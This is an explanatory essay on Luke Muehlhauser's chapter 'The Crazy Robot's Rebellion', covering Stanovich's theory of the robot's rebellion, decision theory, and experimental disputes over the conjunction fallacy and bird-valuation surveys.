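# "The Crazy Robot's Rebellion": Luke Muehlhauser on Humans as Flawed Robots

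## What the chapter argues

*The Crazy Robot's Rebellion* is a short chapter of Luke Muehlhauser's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, a book about machines that may one day surpass human intelligence. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that could begin once machines can improve their own design. This chapter, though, is almost entirely about people. Muehlhauser argues that humans are robots of a kind, which evolution built to spread genes, and that they reason badly by the standards of logic and probability. He says training in rationality lets them rebel against their default programming. The chapter is fifth of fifteen in the book's *Contents* and the last of four on rationality before the book turns to AI.

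Muehlhauser lost his Christian faith and started the blog Common Sense Atheism. In 2010 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion on Less Wrong, a website about rationality, as he recounts in *My Own Story*, the book's opening chapter. He led the Singularity Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, from 2011 to 2015, and it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in that time, according to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2015 he joined the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki. Coefficient Giving's profile *Luke Muehlhauser* lists him as its current Managing Director, AI Governance & International Policy.

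The book began as a web series called *Facing the Singularity*, the title given in the Computer History Museum's biography *Luke Muehlhauser*. Muehlhauser opened the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page* on 26 November 2011, according to GreaterWrong (2011), a site that carries Less Wrong's posts. The website's records for its Swedish edition date the chapter on *Star Trek*'s Mr. Spock, *Varför Spock inte är rationell* (2011), to 30 November and the chapter on robots, *De galna robotarnas uppro* (2011), to 7 December. MIRI (2013) announced the e-book on 13 April 2013. One reader on the discussion page regretted the new title, arguing that "singularity" had decades of science fiction behind it and would have sold more copies.

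### The standard of good reasoning

Muehlhauser calls humans "crazy" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. People are crazy to the extent that they break the rules of logic, probability theory or decision theory in regular, predictable ways. *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, the book's second chapter, defines a cognitive bias as a particular way of violating these rules. Muehlhauser calls the rules the laws of thought and defends them in *The Laws of Thought*, the chapter just before *The Crazy Robot's Rebellion*.

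Muehlhauser gives logic the shortest defence. If someone tells him that a car is both 100% red and 100% blue, at the same time and in the same way, he concludes that the two of them are speaking different languages, because part of what he means by "100% red" is that the car is not also blue. He treats probability as an extension of logic that measures how likely a proposition is to be true given everything else one believes. He argues that its axioms follow from requiring only that probability agree with common sense, including logic, and that two ways of calculating the same probability give the same answer.

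He adds a betting argument known as the Dutch book. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain also at 60% should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and collects one dollar whatever the weather, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. Beliefs that obey the axioms never expose her to such a sure loss.

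Decision theory extends the rules from belief to action. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, according to how much the person wants it. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Muehlhauser's example is a parent with an injured leg, walking beside a freeway with a young daughter, who notices an ice cream stand on the far side. A scoop of ice cream is worth 40 units of utility to the parent and the daughter's death −274,000. If the parent sends her across, there is a 60% chance of ice cream and a 5% chance that a car kills her. With every other outcome counted as zero, the sum is

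0.6 × 40 + 0.05 × (−274,000) = 24 − 13,700 = −13,676

so the parent should do something else. Common sense needs no arithmetic to reach that verdict, but the formula also yields a threshold. With the other figures fixed, and staying put worth zero, the errand would break even only if the risk of death fell to about 1 in 11,400.

Muehlhauser justifies maximizing expected utility, rather than trying to keep the worst possible loss small, with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences satisfy a few axioms, the agent can act consistently with them only by choosing the action with the highest expected utility. One axiom is transitivity, which says that whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a little to trade B for A, a little more to trade A for C, and more again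 to trade C for B. She ends up with what she started with and less money. Muehlhauser says that the result is widely accepted and moves on quickly. The mathematics is widely accepted, but economists and philosophers have argued for decades over another of the axioms, independence, which holds that a preference between two gambles should stay the same when each is mixed with the same third gamble.

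A rational agent maximizes expected utility, and Muehlhauser closes the chapter by observing that humans are not rational agents. He does not expect them to calculate all day. The brain is too slow for that, he writes, and in *Why Spock is Not Rational* he insists that a rational person will rely on intuition wherever it gives better results, as it can for an experienced player in speed chess. This makes the word "crazy" imprecise, because a heuristic, or mental shortcut, may break the laws of probability on a puzzle and still be the best tool for a person with ten seconds to decide. To show that people reason badly in the sense that matters to him, one therefore has to know how much such violations worsen their decisions, as well as how many there are.

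### From Linda to the rebellion

The chapter opens with a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and bright; she studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and took part in antinuclear demonstrations. The reader has to rank eight descriptions of her by likelihood. Students ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". That cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In symbols,

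P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist | teller) ≤ P(teller)

because the second factor is at most 1. If the chance that Linda is a bank teller were 5%, and the chance that she is a feminist given that she is one were 90%, the combined description would have a probability of 4.5%. Muehlhauser draws a general lesson from the case: each added detail makes a story less probable, while to a human listener it often makes the story more convincing.

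The chapter then briefly lists further errors. People will pay hardly more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000. The number on a spun wheel influences their guesses about the share of African nations in the United Nations. News of two plane crashes makes them reluctant to fly, although flying has become no more dangerous. They draw different conclusions from the same information when it is presented differently, look for evidence to support what they already think, and mostly keep doing what they did before.

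The last bias Muehlhauser discusses, which he calls perhaps the scariest, is the sophistication effect. The most knowledgeable people are more prone to several of these biases because they know more that they can use to argue against unwelcome facts. He infers that learning about biases "can hurt you if you're not careful". But the work he cites concerns how people evaluate political beliefs, and he doesn't explain why it should apply to knowledge of biases, which someone who knows a lot about politics may not have. The worry is still natural, since a person who has learned the name of every fallacy can find one in any opponent's argument. It also bears on his own remedy, which includes a great deal of study of this same material.

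Muehlhauser then turns from people's errors to their nature. He imagines a reader who has studied the causes of human belief long enough to be shocked. She had supposed that biases corrupted a rational homunculus inside her, a small person at the controls. Now she concludes that the program she calls herself "just *is* heuristics and biases". She is a kluge, an improvised patchwork of evolved parts, and a vehicle for spreading genes without using much energy on thought.

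The good news, according to Muehlhauser, is that these robots have realized they are robots and can stage a "robot's rebellion" through "rational self-determination". The phrase "robot's rebellion" and the theory behind it come from the psychologist Keith Stanovich. Muehlhauser does not address who does the rebelling if no rational self exists underneath. He describes two techniques for the rebellion, which are part of what he calls "military-grade rationality training" and researchers call debiasing.

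"Consider the opposite" means asking why one's first judgment might be wrong. Muehlhauser takes the technique from a 2004 handbook chapter by Richard Larrick, who reports that it reduces overconfidence, hindsight bias (the feeling, after an event, that one knew it all along) and anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number, such as the one on the wheel). Larrick says it should work because a first judgment rests on whatever evidence association brings to mind, which is too narrow a sample, and looking for opposing reasons widens it.

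Cognitive override has two steps. A person first notices that she is speaking or acting on an intuition; then, if the matter is important, she sets the intuition aside and applies the laws of thought. Muehlhauser illustrates it with a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs ten cents. The bat would then cost $1.10 by itself and the pair $1.20. Writing *b* for the price of the ball gives

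*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10

and so *b* = 0.05, or five cents. The second step is available only to someone who has already learned the algebra, or the logic or probability theory that another problem requires. Hence the demand with which the chapter ends: those who really want to know what is true will spend "thousands of hours" on the laws of thought, on human error and on practising the skills. After that, he writes, they may be able to rebel, and perhaps even to navigate an intelligence explosion.

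### The argument as premises and conclusion

Muehlhauser writes to persuade and does not number the steps of his argument. The steps below are in order, each with the evidence it needs.

1. *Logic, probability theory and decision theory are the right standard for belief and choice.* No experiment can settle this. It needs arguments about consistency, sure losses and the axioms of preference.
2. *Human judgment departs from that standard systematically.* This needs experiments on problems with a known right answer, in which people's errors lean the same way. Random slips would not do.
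3. *No rational self lies beneath the shortcuts; the shortcuts are the mind.* This needs a tested account of how the mind works, and in particular evidence against the rival picture of a capable reasoner whom quick intuitions often pre-empt.
4. *Evolution shaped the shortcuts to spread genes, and what spreads genes can conflict with what a person wants.* This needs evolutionary biology, and also some account of which wants are the person's own.
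5. *Training can bring judgment closer to the standard.* This needs trials that compare trained with untrained people, preferably some time afterwards and on unfamiliar problems.
6. *Training that is sufficient for the purpose takes thousands of hours.* This needs measurements of how much people improve as the hours add up.

*Conclusion: people who want true beliefs and success in their own goals should train on that scale, and by doing so they can rebel against their default programming.*

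The chapter supports its claims unevenly. Most of its ten footnotes are for the claims about error and training. The passage on the homunculus has no footnotes, only hyperlinks, which are preserved in the website's record of the chapter. Several lead to sales pages for books, including *The Selfish Gene* and *Kluge*. A long list of mistakes cannot establish that passage's claim, because a sound reasoner who is often too hurried to be consulted would produce the same list. Muehlhauser assumes, in using the word "rebellion", that genes and persons may conflict, but he never argues for it.

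Even the claim about systematic error is harder to establish than it looks from the list, as a dispute on the discussion page showed. One reader did not see what was crazy about the bird example, because what people will pay depends mostly on their income. Someone who has set aside $100 for charity and offers all of it for 2,000 birds, the reader argued, has nothing more to offer for 200,000. Others replied that a budget can be divided, so someone who would give half of it for the smaller number should give more for the larger, since the same money now does more good. But one of them conceded that someone who needs 2,000 birds to preserve a breeding population has good reason to pay little for the next 18,000. Under decision theory, a choice is an error only relative to a set of goals, so an experimenter has to know or assume what people value before concluding that they chose wrongly.

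### Thousands of hours

Another reader thought the chapter's closing demand for thousands of hours sounded like an awful lot, since it meant at least three hours a day on almost every day for two years. The reader allowed that Muehlhauser might have left out an argument for brevity, or might have meant hundreds, and asked whether he had spent thousands himself. The reader had taken 38 minutes and 12 seconds to read one per cent of the Sequences, the long series of essays on rationality at the core of Less Wrong, so the whole would take just over 60 hours. A workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches such skills, lasts four days and so cannot exceed 60 hours. At the reader's pace, 2,000 hours would be enough to read the Sequences more than thirty times.

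The complaint is fair, because the chapter has many notes and links but gives neither for "thousands of hours", although "laws of thought" and "teachable rationality skills" in the same sentence are both linked. A commenter who defended the figure cited the rule that expertise takes 10,000 hours, and suggested spreading the work over twelve years at half an hour a day. That rule is weak support. *The 10,000-Hour Rule is a myth* recounts that Malcolm Gladwell popularized it from research by the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who rejected the popular version in print. The best violinists in Ericsson's research had averaged ten thousand hours of practice, and less accomplished ones five thousand. These averages for a musical skill don't establish a minimum for any other skill.

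Another commenter on the page made a more fundamental objection, that ten thousand hours is a figure for experts and nobody has time to become an expert in everything. Muehlhauser had made the same point three chapters earlier, where he remarks that some people he knows would do better to spend less time studying rationality and more on, say, their social skills. His own decision theory supports the objection. An hour of study is an hour a person can't spend on something else, and the right number of hours is the one that maximizes her expected utility. That number could conceivably run to thousands for a researcher whose work depends on judging uncertain evidence, but Muehlhauser gives no reason to think it does for most people who want to know what is true.

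## The theory borrowed from Stanovich

Muehlhauser assumes that what spreads a person's genes can conflict with what she wants. Keith Stanovich had argued for this in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), a book that combines evolutionary biology with the psychology of reasoning. His theory includes much that Muehlhauser leaves out, but Stanovich disagrees with him that the mind consists only of shortcuts.

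### Genes, vehicles and two kinds of thinking

Stanovich takes his biology from *The Selfish Gene* (1976), in which the zoologist Richard Dawkins distinguished replicators, such as genes, from vehicles, such as people. A replicator is anything that gets copied, and the first ones were molecules in the chemical soup of the early Earth. Replicators became common if they lasted and copied themselves accurately and often. Some developed protective coatings and later more elaborate containers, which Dawkins calls vehicles. A vehicle deals with the outside world, and its success there determines how many copies of its replicators survive.

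Stanovich writes that most people get this relation backwards and suppose that genes exist to help people reproduce themselves. But reproduction does not copy a person. A child receives a random half of each parent's genes, so a descendant five generations later is expected to carry (1/2)⁵, or one thirty-second, of a person's genes. Dawkins's example is Elizabeth II, who descended directly from William the Conqueror and quite probably carried none of his genes. A gene's "interests" or "goals" are shorthand for whatever would leave more copies of it, since genes have no desires.

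The philosopher David Hull prefers to call an organism an "interactor", which sounds less passive, and Stanovich agrees that the word is more accurate. But Stanovich says openly that he keeps "vehicle" and "robot" because he wants readers to find the picture disturbing enough to reform their thinking. His argument does not require people to be robots in a sense that would rule out deliberation.

He then describes the mind of such a vehicle, which has autonomous systems and an analytic system. The autonomous systems are fast processes that run whenever their trigger appears, without needing conscious control. They include emotional reactions, mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems, such as recognizing faces, and skills practised until they need no attention. The analytic system is slow, deliberate reasoning. Evans and Stanovich (2013) call the fast processes Type 1 and the slow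 ones Type 2. They argue that Type 2 processes support hypothetical thinking and make heavy demands on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. The autonomous systems supply a default response, which stands unless deliberate reasoning intervenes.

Someone choosing between two jobs, for example, has to imagine herself in each of them without confusing either with the job she has. Stanovich calls this decoupling and treats it as the defining feature of the analytic system. Decoupling is tiring, and he suggests that evolution kept it that way because an animal absorbed in imaginary worlds neglects the real one.

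Natural selection could produce such a system because fixed responses work only where circumstances repeat. In her review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore explains Stanovich's account. A bacterium's genes may specify exactly how it behaves in a given situation, which Stanovich calls a short leash. NASA's engineers cannot control a vehicle on Mars this closely because their signals take too long to arrive, so they give it general goals and enough flexible intelligence to pursue them. Long-lived animals in complicated surroundings are on a similarly long leash. An animal with this kind of intelligence may satisfy its general goals in ways that do nothing for its genes.

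Contraception is the clearest case. Evolution gave people a desire for sex because, among their ancestors, sex led to children. A couple who use contraception satisfy the desire without having children, which suits them but leaves fewer copies of their genes. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa opens *Two-Track Minds*, his review of the book, with a Monty Python sketch about contraception. He grants that contraception is against nature but says that rationality often is too.

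A taste for sugar is a less tidy example. As the philosopher Sven Walter explains in his 2006 review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, a liking for sweet and fatty food helped people's ancestors to get enough energy, but it persists now that doughnuts are on sale at every corner. Someone who wants a long and healthy life has reason to resist it, though a diet that ruins her health may do her genes no good either. In a radio interview, Point of Inquiry's *Keith Stanovich* (2007), Stanovich gave two separate reasons why inherited impulses can harm people: natural selection favours genes over persons, and it shaped those impulses in an environment unlike today's. The contraception example depends on the first reason. The harm from sugar comes mostly from the second, since a change of environment can make an old impulse bad for both the person and her genes.

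In the same interview, Stanovich describes two stages of the rebellion, the first of which is to be rational. Logic and decision theory start from a person's own beliefs and goals, so by following them she pursues her goals and not those of her genes. He thinks this matters most for decisions her ancestors never faced, such as how to invest for retirement, where a quick feeling is a poor guide.

The other stage is to examine the goals themselves, because genes are not the only replicators. Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads from mind to mind, such as a tune, a fashion or a religious doctrine. Stanovich accepts that most beliefs probably spread because they are useful to their holders. His argument requires only that a belief can spread without being true or doing its holder any good. His extreme case is a suicide bomber's beliefs, which destroy the bomber but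 may still win converts through his example. In Stanovich's view, someone who rejects her genes' goals but pursues others she absorbed without reflection is no freer than before.

He offers some rules for choosing among memes. People should avoid memes that harm them, prefer true beliefs, and be wary of desires that would close off other desires later, such as the desire to join a cult. They should also distrust any idea that comes with instructions not to question it. The claim that blood circulates doesn't need such instructions, because anyone can check it.

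### What Muehlhauser took

The links in the web version of Muehlhauser's chapter show where he found the ideas for his robot metaphor. He links "built" to *The Selfish Gene*, "kluge" to the psychologist Gary Marcus's book of that name, "the software program that is me" to the psychologist Robert Kurzban's *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*, and "homunculus" to a post on his own blog. "Robot's rebellion" links to Wikipedia's article on metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). In the footnote to the sentence containing that phrase, he cites Stanovich's 2008 paper "Higher-Order Preferences and the Master Rationality Motive".

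The e-book's *Bibliography* includes the 2008 paper but not Stanovich's 2004 book or those by Dawkins, Marcus and Kurzban. Muehlhauser's wording clearly owes a debt to the 2004 book, though. The publisher's description of that book includes his phrase "rational self-determination" and a sentence about the only robots to have discovered what they are. A reader could find both phrases without opening the book, so they don't show how much of it Muehlhauser used.

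Muehlhauser leaves out memes. This is surprising, because religious faith is one of Stanovich's standard examples of an idea that people acquire without reflection, and Muehlhauser's own book begins with his loss of it. The omission also removes most of the reason for the second stage. He promises that the rebels will "clarify our goals", but "consider the opposite" and cognitive override both correct judgments. Neither would help someone find out whether she ought to want what she wants, which is the subject of the paper he cites.

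Stanovich's account of memes also applies to Muehlhauser's remedy, rationality training. A reader who takes it up adopts other people's ideas and is asked to spend thousands of hours on them. By Stanovich's rules, she should ask whether the ideas are true, whether they allow criticism, and what else she will have to give up for them. Muehlhauser's warning about the sophistication effect addresses some of this, but it concerns how people defend beliefs they already have, not how they acquire new ones.

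### Who rebels?

If a person simply is a bundle of heuristics and biases, it is hard to see who could rebel against them. D.J. Grothe raised much the same problem when he interviewed Stanovich for Point of Inquiry, asking who the robot is if there is no self in the brain. Stanovich answered with an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath. Sailors who cannot bring their rotting boat ashore can stand on some planks while they replace others, though they may happen to stand on a rotten one. In the same way, a person does not need an inner self that stands apart from her beliefs and desires. She can use the ones she trusts to examine the rest, and later examine the ones she trusted.

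His theory of higher-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, explains how this could work. Stanovich sets it out in *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* (2011), and the Less Wrong post *Stanovich on CEV* reproduces several pages of the book. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at.) His example is a smoker called John. Let S stand for smoking and N for not smoking, and let A ≻ B mean that John prefers A to B.

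- John likes to smoke: S ≻ N.
- He wishes that he preferred not to: (N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N).
- On further reflection he ranks that wish above his liking for cigarettes: [(N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N)] ≻ [S ≻ N].

The first two lines conflict, so John lacks what Stanovich, borrowing a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick, calls rational integration. The third line puts pressure on him to change the first. He might join a programme for quitting, see his doctor or stay out of smoky bars. But if the third judgment went the other way, and John cared more about smoking than about his wish to be rid of the desire, the wish might fade until he was content to smoke. Stanovich uses the term "master rationality motive" for the desire to bring one's beliefs and preferences into rational agreement. This desire makes John unwilling to leave the conflict alone.

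On this account the rebel is John himself, a creature that can represent its own desires, compare them and care whether they agree. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that acts on its desires without caring which desires it has. An addict who hates his addiction may behave just like one who has never thought about it, but only the first has a reason to rebel. This is a good answer to the objection that a rebellion needs a homunculus, because rebelling takes only ordinary abilities that people plainly have.

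The desire for agreement among one's preferences does not guarantee that the rebellion will go well. John's preferences would agree equally well if he quit smoking or if he stopped minding that he smokes, so this desire alone gives him no reason to choose one over the other. The more reflective preference is also not always the better one. Blackmore recounts Stanovich's example of Huckleberry Finn, who wants to help his friend Jim escape from slavery but feels guilty because he has learned that doing so is wrong. Huck's gut feeling is right, and the principle that condemns it is a harmful meme. Stanovich replies that Huck acquired the principle without reflection and would reject it if he examined it well. He might, but he would have to examine it using other ideas from the same upbringing.

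Blackmore accepts that there is no inner self and no neutral standpoint from which to judge memes, but she asks a harder question about why reasoning should serve the vehicle's interests. Someone might decide that human beings are a scourge and put the ecosystem first, or care more about great science and literature than about any organism. She ended her own book on memes by saying "there is no one to rebel". Her objection is strong if the vehicle's interests are the survival and comfort of one human body, because nothing in evolutionary theory makes those the right things to want. It is much weaker if they are whatever goals a person would endorse after reflection. A woman who gives up comfort to protect a forest is then acting for herself in the only sense the theory requires, though "putting the vehicle first" is a misleading way to describe what she does.

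Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote most of the Sequences, had considered this kind of rebellion in "Rebelling Within Nature", an essay of July 2008. *[SEQ RERUN] Rebelling Within Nature*, a later discussion post, summarizes his point that people who rebel against their own nature are acting in accordance with that nature, and could not do otherwise. The compassion or curiosity that leads someone to condemn an impulse has an evolutionary and cultural history, just as the impulse does. This fits Neurath's boat well, but is harder to square with Muehlhauser's phrase "default programming", which suggests that only the impulses being resisted are programmed.

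Muehlhauser can therefore use Stanovich's answer only if he gives up part of what he wrote. His imagined reader concludes that she just *is* heuristics and biases. In Stanovich's theory, she also has an analytic system, which she can use to reason and to overrule a shortcut, though it isn't a little person inside her. Muehlhauser's account needs this system too, because nobody could do the algebra for the bat-and-ball problem without it. The reader's next remark, that she is not an agent *designed* to have correct beliefs, is easier to defend. Evolution may have produced the ability to reason for narrow purposes, but people can still use it for others.

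The theory is also in tension with the laws of thought, because a rebel can look less rational than a wanton when judged by consistency alone. Muehlhauser's standard for choice rests on consistent preferences, and Stanovich observes that humans are often less rational than bees by that standard. A bee doesn't wish it wanted something other than nectar, but a person struggling with her own desires is more likely to choose differently from one day to the next, depending on how the choice comes up, and so to break the axioms of rational choice.

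### How the theory has changed

Walter found a practical gap in Stanovich's account. A class in probability will help him stop getting the Linda problem wrong, but just thinking harder will not. Muehlhauser avoids this mistake because his version of cognitive override requires earlier training.

Stanovich has since put more emphasis on such knowledge. In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, an interview published about twenty years after the book, he says that the book's main arguments still stand but stresses two points that the robot metaphor obscures. The first is that the great majority of what the autonomous systems produce is rational. The second is that these systems can contain rules of good reasoning, which he calls mindware, that a person has practised until they come to mind unprompted. A statistician may see the answer to the Linda problem at once, without having to override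 a wrong intuition.

The psychologist Wim De Neys goes further in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2022). He criticizes the assumption that some answers are available only to deliberate thought, and the lack of a good explanation of how people know when to switch to it. The first step of cognitive override is to notice that an intuition needs checking, but if a person's intuition gives her only the wrong answer, it is unclear what would prompt her to doubt it. A well-practised rule could do so by bringing a different answer to mind. This suggests that training works partly by improving people's intuitions, which Muehlhauser's talk of overriding them leaves out.

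### Two complaints in one phrase

The phrase "crazy robot" combines two complaints about people. One is that they reason badly by their own standards, so they hold inconsistent beliefs or fail to get what they want. The other is that they serve their genes' ends instead of their own. Muehlhauser treats evidence that people reason badly as if it were also evidence that they serve their genes.

One of Stanovich's examples, which Walter repeats, shows how different they are. People may choose an insurance policy that costs $80 a month with no deductible over one that costs $40 a month with a $400 yearly deductible, the amount they must pay before the insurer does. The first policy costs $960 a year, and the second costs between $480 and $880, depending on their claims. If the policies are otherwise the same, anyone who chooses the first loses at least $80 a year, and their genes gain nothing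 from it.

A person can also serve her genes while reasoning very well. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible and worked out which sperm banks would accept him would break none of the laws of thought. Couples who use contraception defeat their genes' ends without any training in probability. Contraception is the most widespread robot's rebellion in history, and it has depended far more on a reliable product than on thousands of hours of study.

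Almost all the biases Muehlhauser lists support only the complaint about bad reasoning. Walter asks how it could help anyone's genes to fail the Linda problem, or to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A defender of Stanovich can reply that the genes need not benefit from each mistake, because a shortcut that saves time and energy can spread if it works on average. Muehlhauser hints at this when he describes a robot that propagates genes without spending much energy on thought. This would explain how evolution could have produced the errors, but it doesn't show that they set genes against persons. A woman who drives across the country instead of flying because she has just heard about two plane crashes takes on a greater risk of death, which is bad for her and for her genes. Correcting such a mistake serves both, so it isn't a rebellion against her genes.

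The tendency to look for evidence that supports one's views is a more promising example. Kurzban argues that some false beliefs persist because they help people persuade others and look good. If he is right, a person who wants the truth may have a mind that evolved partly to win arguments, so her goals would conflict with what spread her ancestors' genes. Muehlhauser links to Kurzban's book but does not make this argument, which would have supported his point better than the Linda problem does.

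In *Break the shackles of genes and memes and escape to utopia* (2004), a review for Times Higher Education, the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby defends one supposed error much as the reader on the discussion page defended the answers about birds. One jar holds nine white sweets and one red, and another holds 92 white and eight red. Many people who want a red sweet choose the larger jar, although their chance falls from 10% to 8%. Thimbleby replies that outside the laboratory eight ways to win are often more useful than one, and that only the larger jar could yield more than one red sweet. This is true but does little to excuse the choice, because someone who may draw only one sweet has no use for the other seven red ones. Even with two draws, the chance of getting two reds is 8/100 × 7/99, or about 0.6%.

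Thimbleby is more persuasive about the remedy. He puts more hope in adapting social structures and computers to people's weaknesses than in rebelling against human nature. For example, if an insurer had to print the highest possible yearly cost beside each monthly price, its customers could see which policy was cheaper without any training.

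## What experiments show about bias and training

To support his claim that humans are crazy, Muehlhauser cites experiments that psychologists have since repeated and disputed. He calls the Linda problem Exhibit A, and the argument over it has lasted for decades.

### Linda and the word "probable"

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested in many ways whether people obey the rule that a person can never be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. The rule holds whether or not being a feminist and being a bank teller are related.

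| What Tversky and Kahneman asked about Linda | Who answered | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight descriptions by probability | 88 students with no statistics | 89% |
| Rank the same eight | 32 doctoral students in decision science | 85% |
| Choose the more probable of two | 142 students | 85% |
| Choose one of the two to bet on, for $10 | 60 students | 56% |
| Rate the probability of each on a scale | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

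They attribute the error to representativeness, meaning that people judge how probable it is that Linda is a bank teller by how much she resembles one. When they described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule. Experts make the same mistake in their own field. Practising doctors considered a patient with a blood clot in the lung, and most thought partial paralysis together with shortness of breath was more likely than partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% broke the rule.

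The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that participants and experimenters may mean different things by "probable". Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that the sketch of Linda is irrelevant to the mathematical question, since the rule holds whatever she is like. Listeners normally assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason, so they look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the sketch useful, such as "plausible". In that sense, "feminist bank teller" may well be the better answer. When 18 students in Munich explained "probable" as if to someone whose German was poor, only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical.

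Hertwig and Gigerenzer then asked other students how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of 20 students broke the rule in one experiment, and 3 of 23 did in another. But when students read about the same 200 women and had to estimate the probability that one of them, picked at random, was a bank teller, instead of a count, 16 of 24 broke the rule.

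Wording cannot explain everything, though. Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of the doctors whether they had assumed that a symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said no. The two psychologists also devised a game that avoids the word "probable". A player chooses a sequence of colors and wins $25 if it turns up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The sequence GRGRRR contains RGRRR, so it can't turn up unless the shorter one does too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, which has a more typical share of greens.

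Gigerenzer also has a more philosophical objection, which Vranas describes in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*. If probability describes only how often repeated events occur, a single case such as Linda's has no probability, and the rules of probability can't apply to it. The $10 bet is a good answer to this because it doesn't require a theory of probability. A bet on "feminist bank teller" is a poor choice because a bet on "bank teller" wins whenever it does.

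In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied that people's estimates of frequencies are biased too. Kahneman and Hertwig later tested this together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Hertwig suspected that people read "bank tellers and feminists" as covering everyone in either group, and expected the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" to remove the effect. The results were mixed.

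Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people, each of whom answered only one of the questions about Linda. Those asked how many of 100 people like her were bank tellers gave an average estimate of 9.9. Those asked about "bank tellers and feminists" gave an average of 18.8, and a clearer phrase made no difference (19.6). The effect did not appear for a second character, James, who had a bohemian past. The average estimate was 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans and artists.

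These results are compatible with Hertwig and Gigerenzer's. Their students saw both questions and could compare the numbers, whereas people who see only one question have only the story to guide them. Tversky and Kahneman think seeing one question is closer to everyday life, and they tested it at a forecasting congress in 1982, where most participants were professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension at 0.47%. The more detailed story seemed over three times as likely, although no individual forecaster contradicted herself.

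Paying people for correct answers and letting them discuss the problem both reduce the conjunction fallacy. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 3,276 people, found that payment raised the odds of a correct answer by 40%, a small effect. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, errors fell dramatically when people could consult each other, and groups of three did better than pairs. Payment does not always remove the error. In *Political Identity and Conjunction Fallacy* (2026), people valued lotteries that paid only if two things both happened, such as a Harris victory and an improving economy, above lotteries on a single outcome, and more strongly so when the combination suited their party.

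Some people misjudge probabilities even when they can see the odds. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) describe a game in which a single player has two blue chips and eight red ones and wins by drawing blue. She plays against a team of two who must both draw blue, one from the same mixture and the other from eight blue chips and two red. Her chance is 20% and theirs is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, yet in an earlier experiment 29% of adults backed the team. Marshall and Meins found that thinking aloud reduced adults' errors about people like Linda but not about the chips.

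### Birds, wheels and political arguments

The claim about birds comes from a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues in two shopping malls. They asked what people would pay to keep migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. Separate groups read that this would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and their average answers were similar, at about $80, $78 and $88.

The reader who objected that payment depends mostly on income was right that income matters. In *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, Drupp, Turk and colleagues combine surveys of what people would pay for the benefits of nature. In a working version, they estimated an income elasticity of around 0.8, so people with 10% more income offer about 8% more. But the bird survey compared groups drawn from the same malls, which should have had similar incomes. Income would explain the flat answers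 only if most shoppers had already reached their limit at 2,000 birds.

The survey's design provides a better defence of the shoppers. Each of them saw only one number, so nobody compared 2,000 birds with 200,000 and refused to pay more for the larger number. Few people know whether 2,000 is a lot of birds to lose, and nobody actually had to pay. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Richard Carson collected over 30 tests that also used separate groups, in reply to critics who believed there were few such tests. Two large surveys he helped run, using in-person interviews and extensive visual aids, found that people offered clearly more for larger benefits. A clear increase may still be much smaller than a proportional one, and economists disagree about how large it should be. Muehlhauser's "we wouldn't pay much more" describes the bird survey fairly but is too sweeping as a statement about people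 in general.

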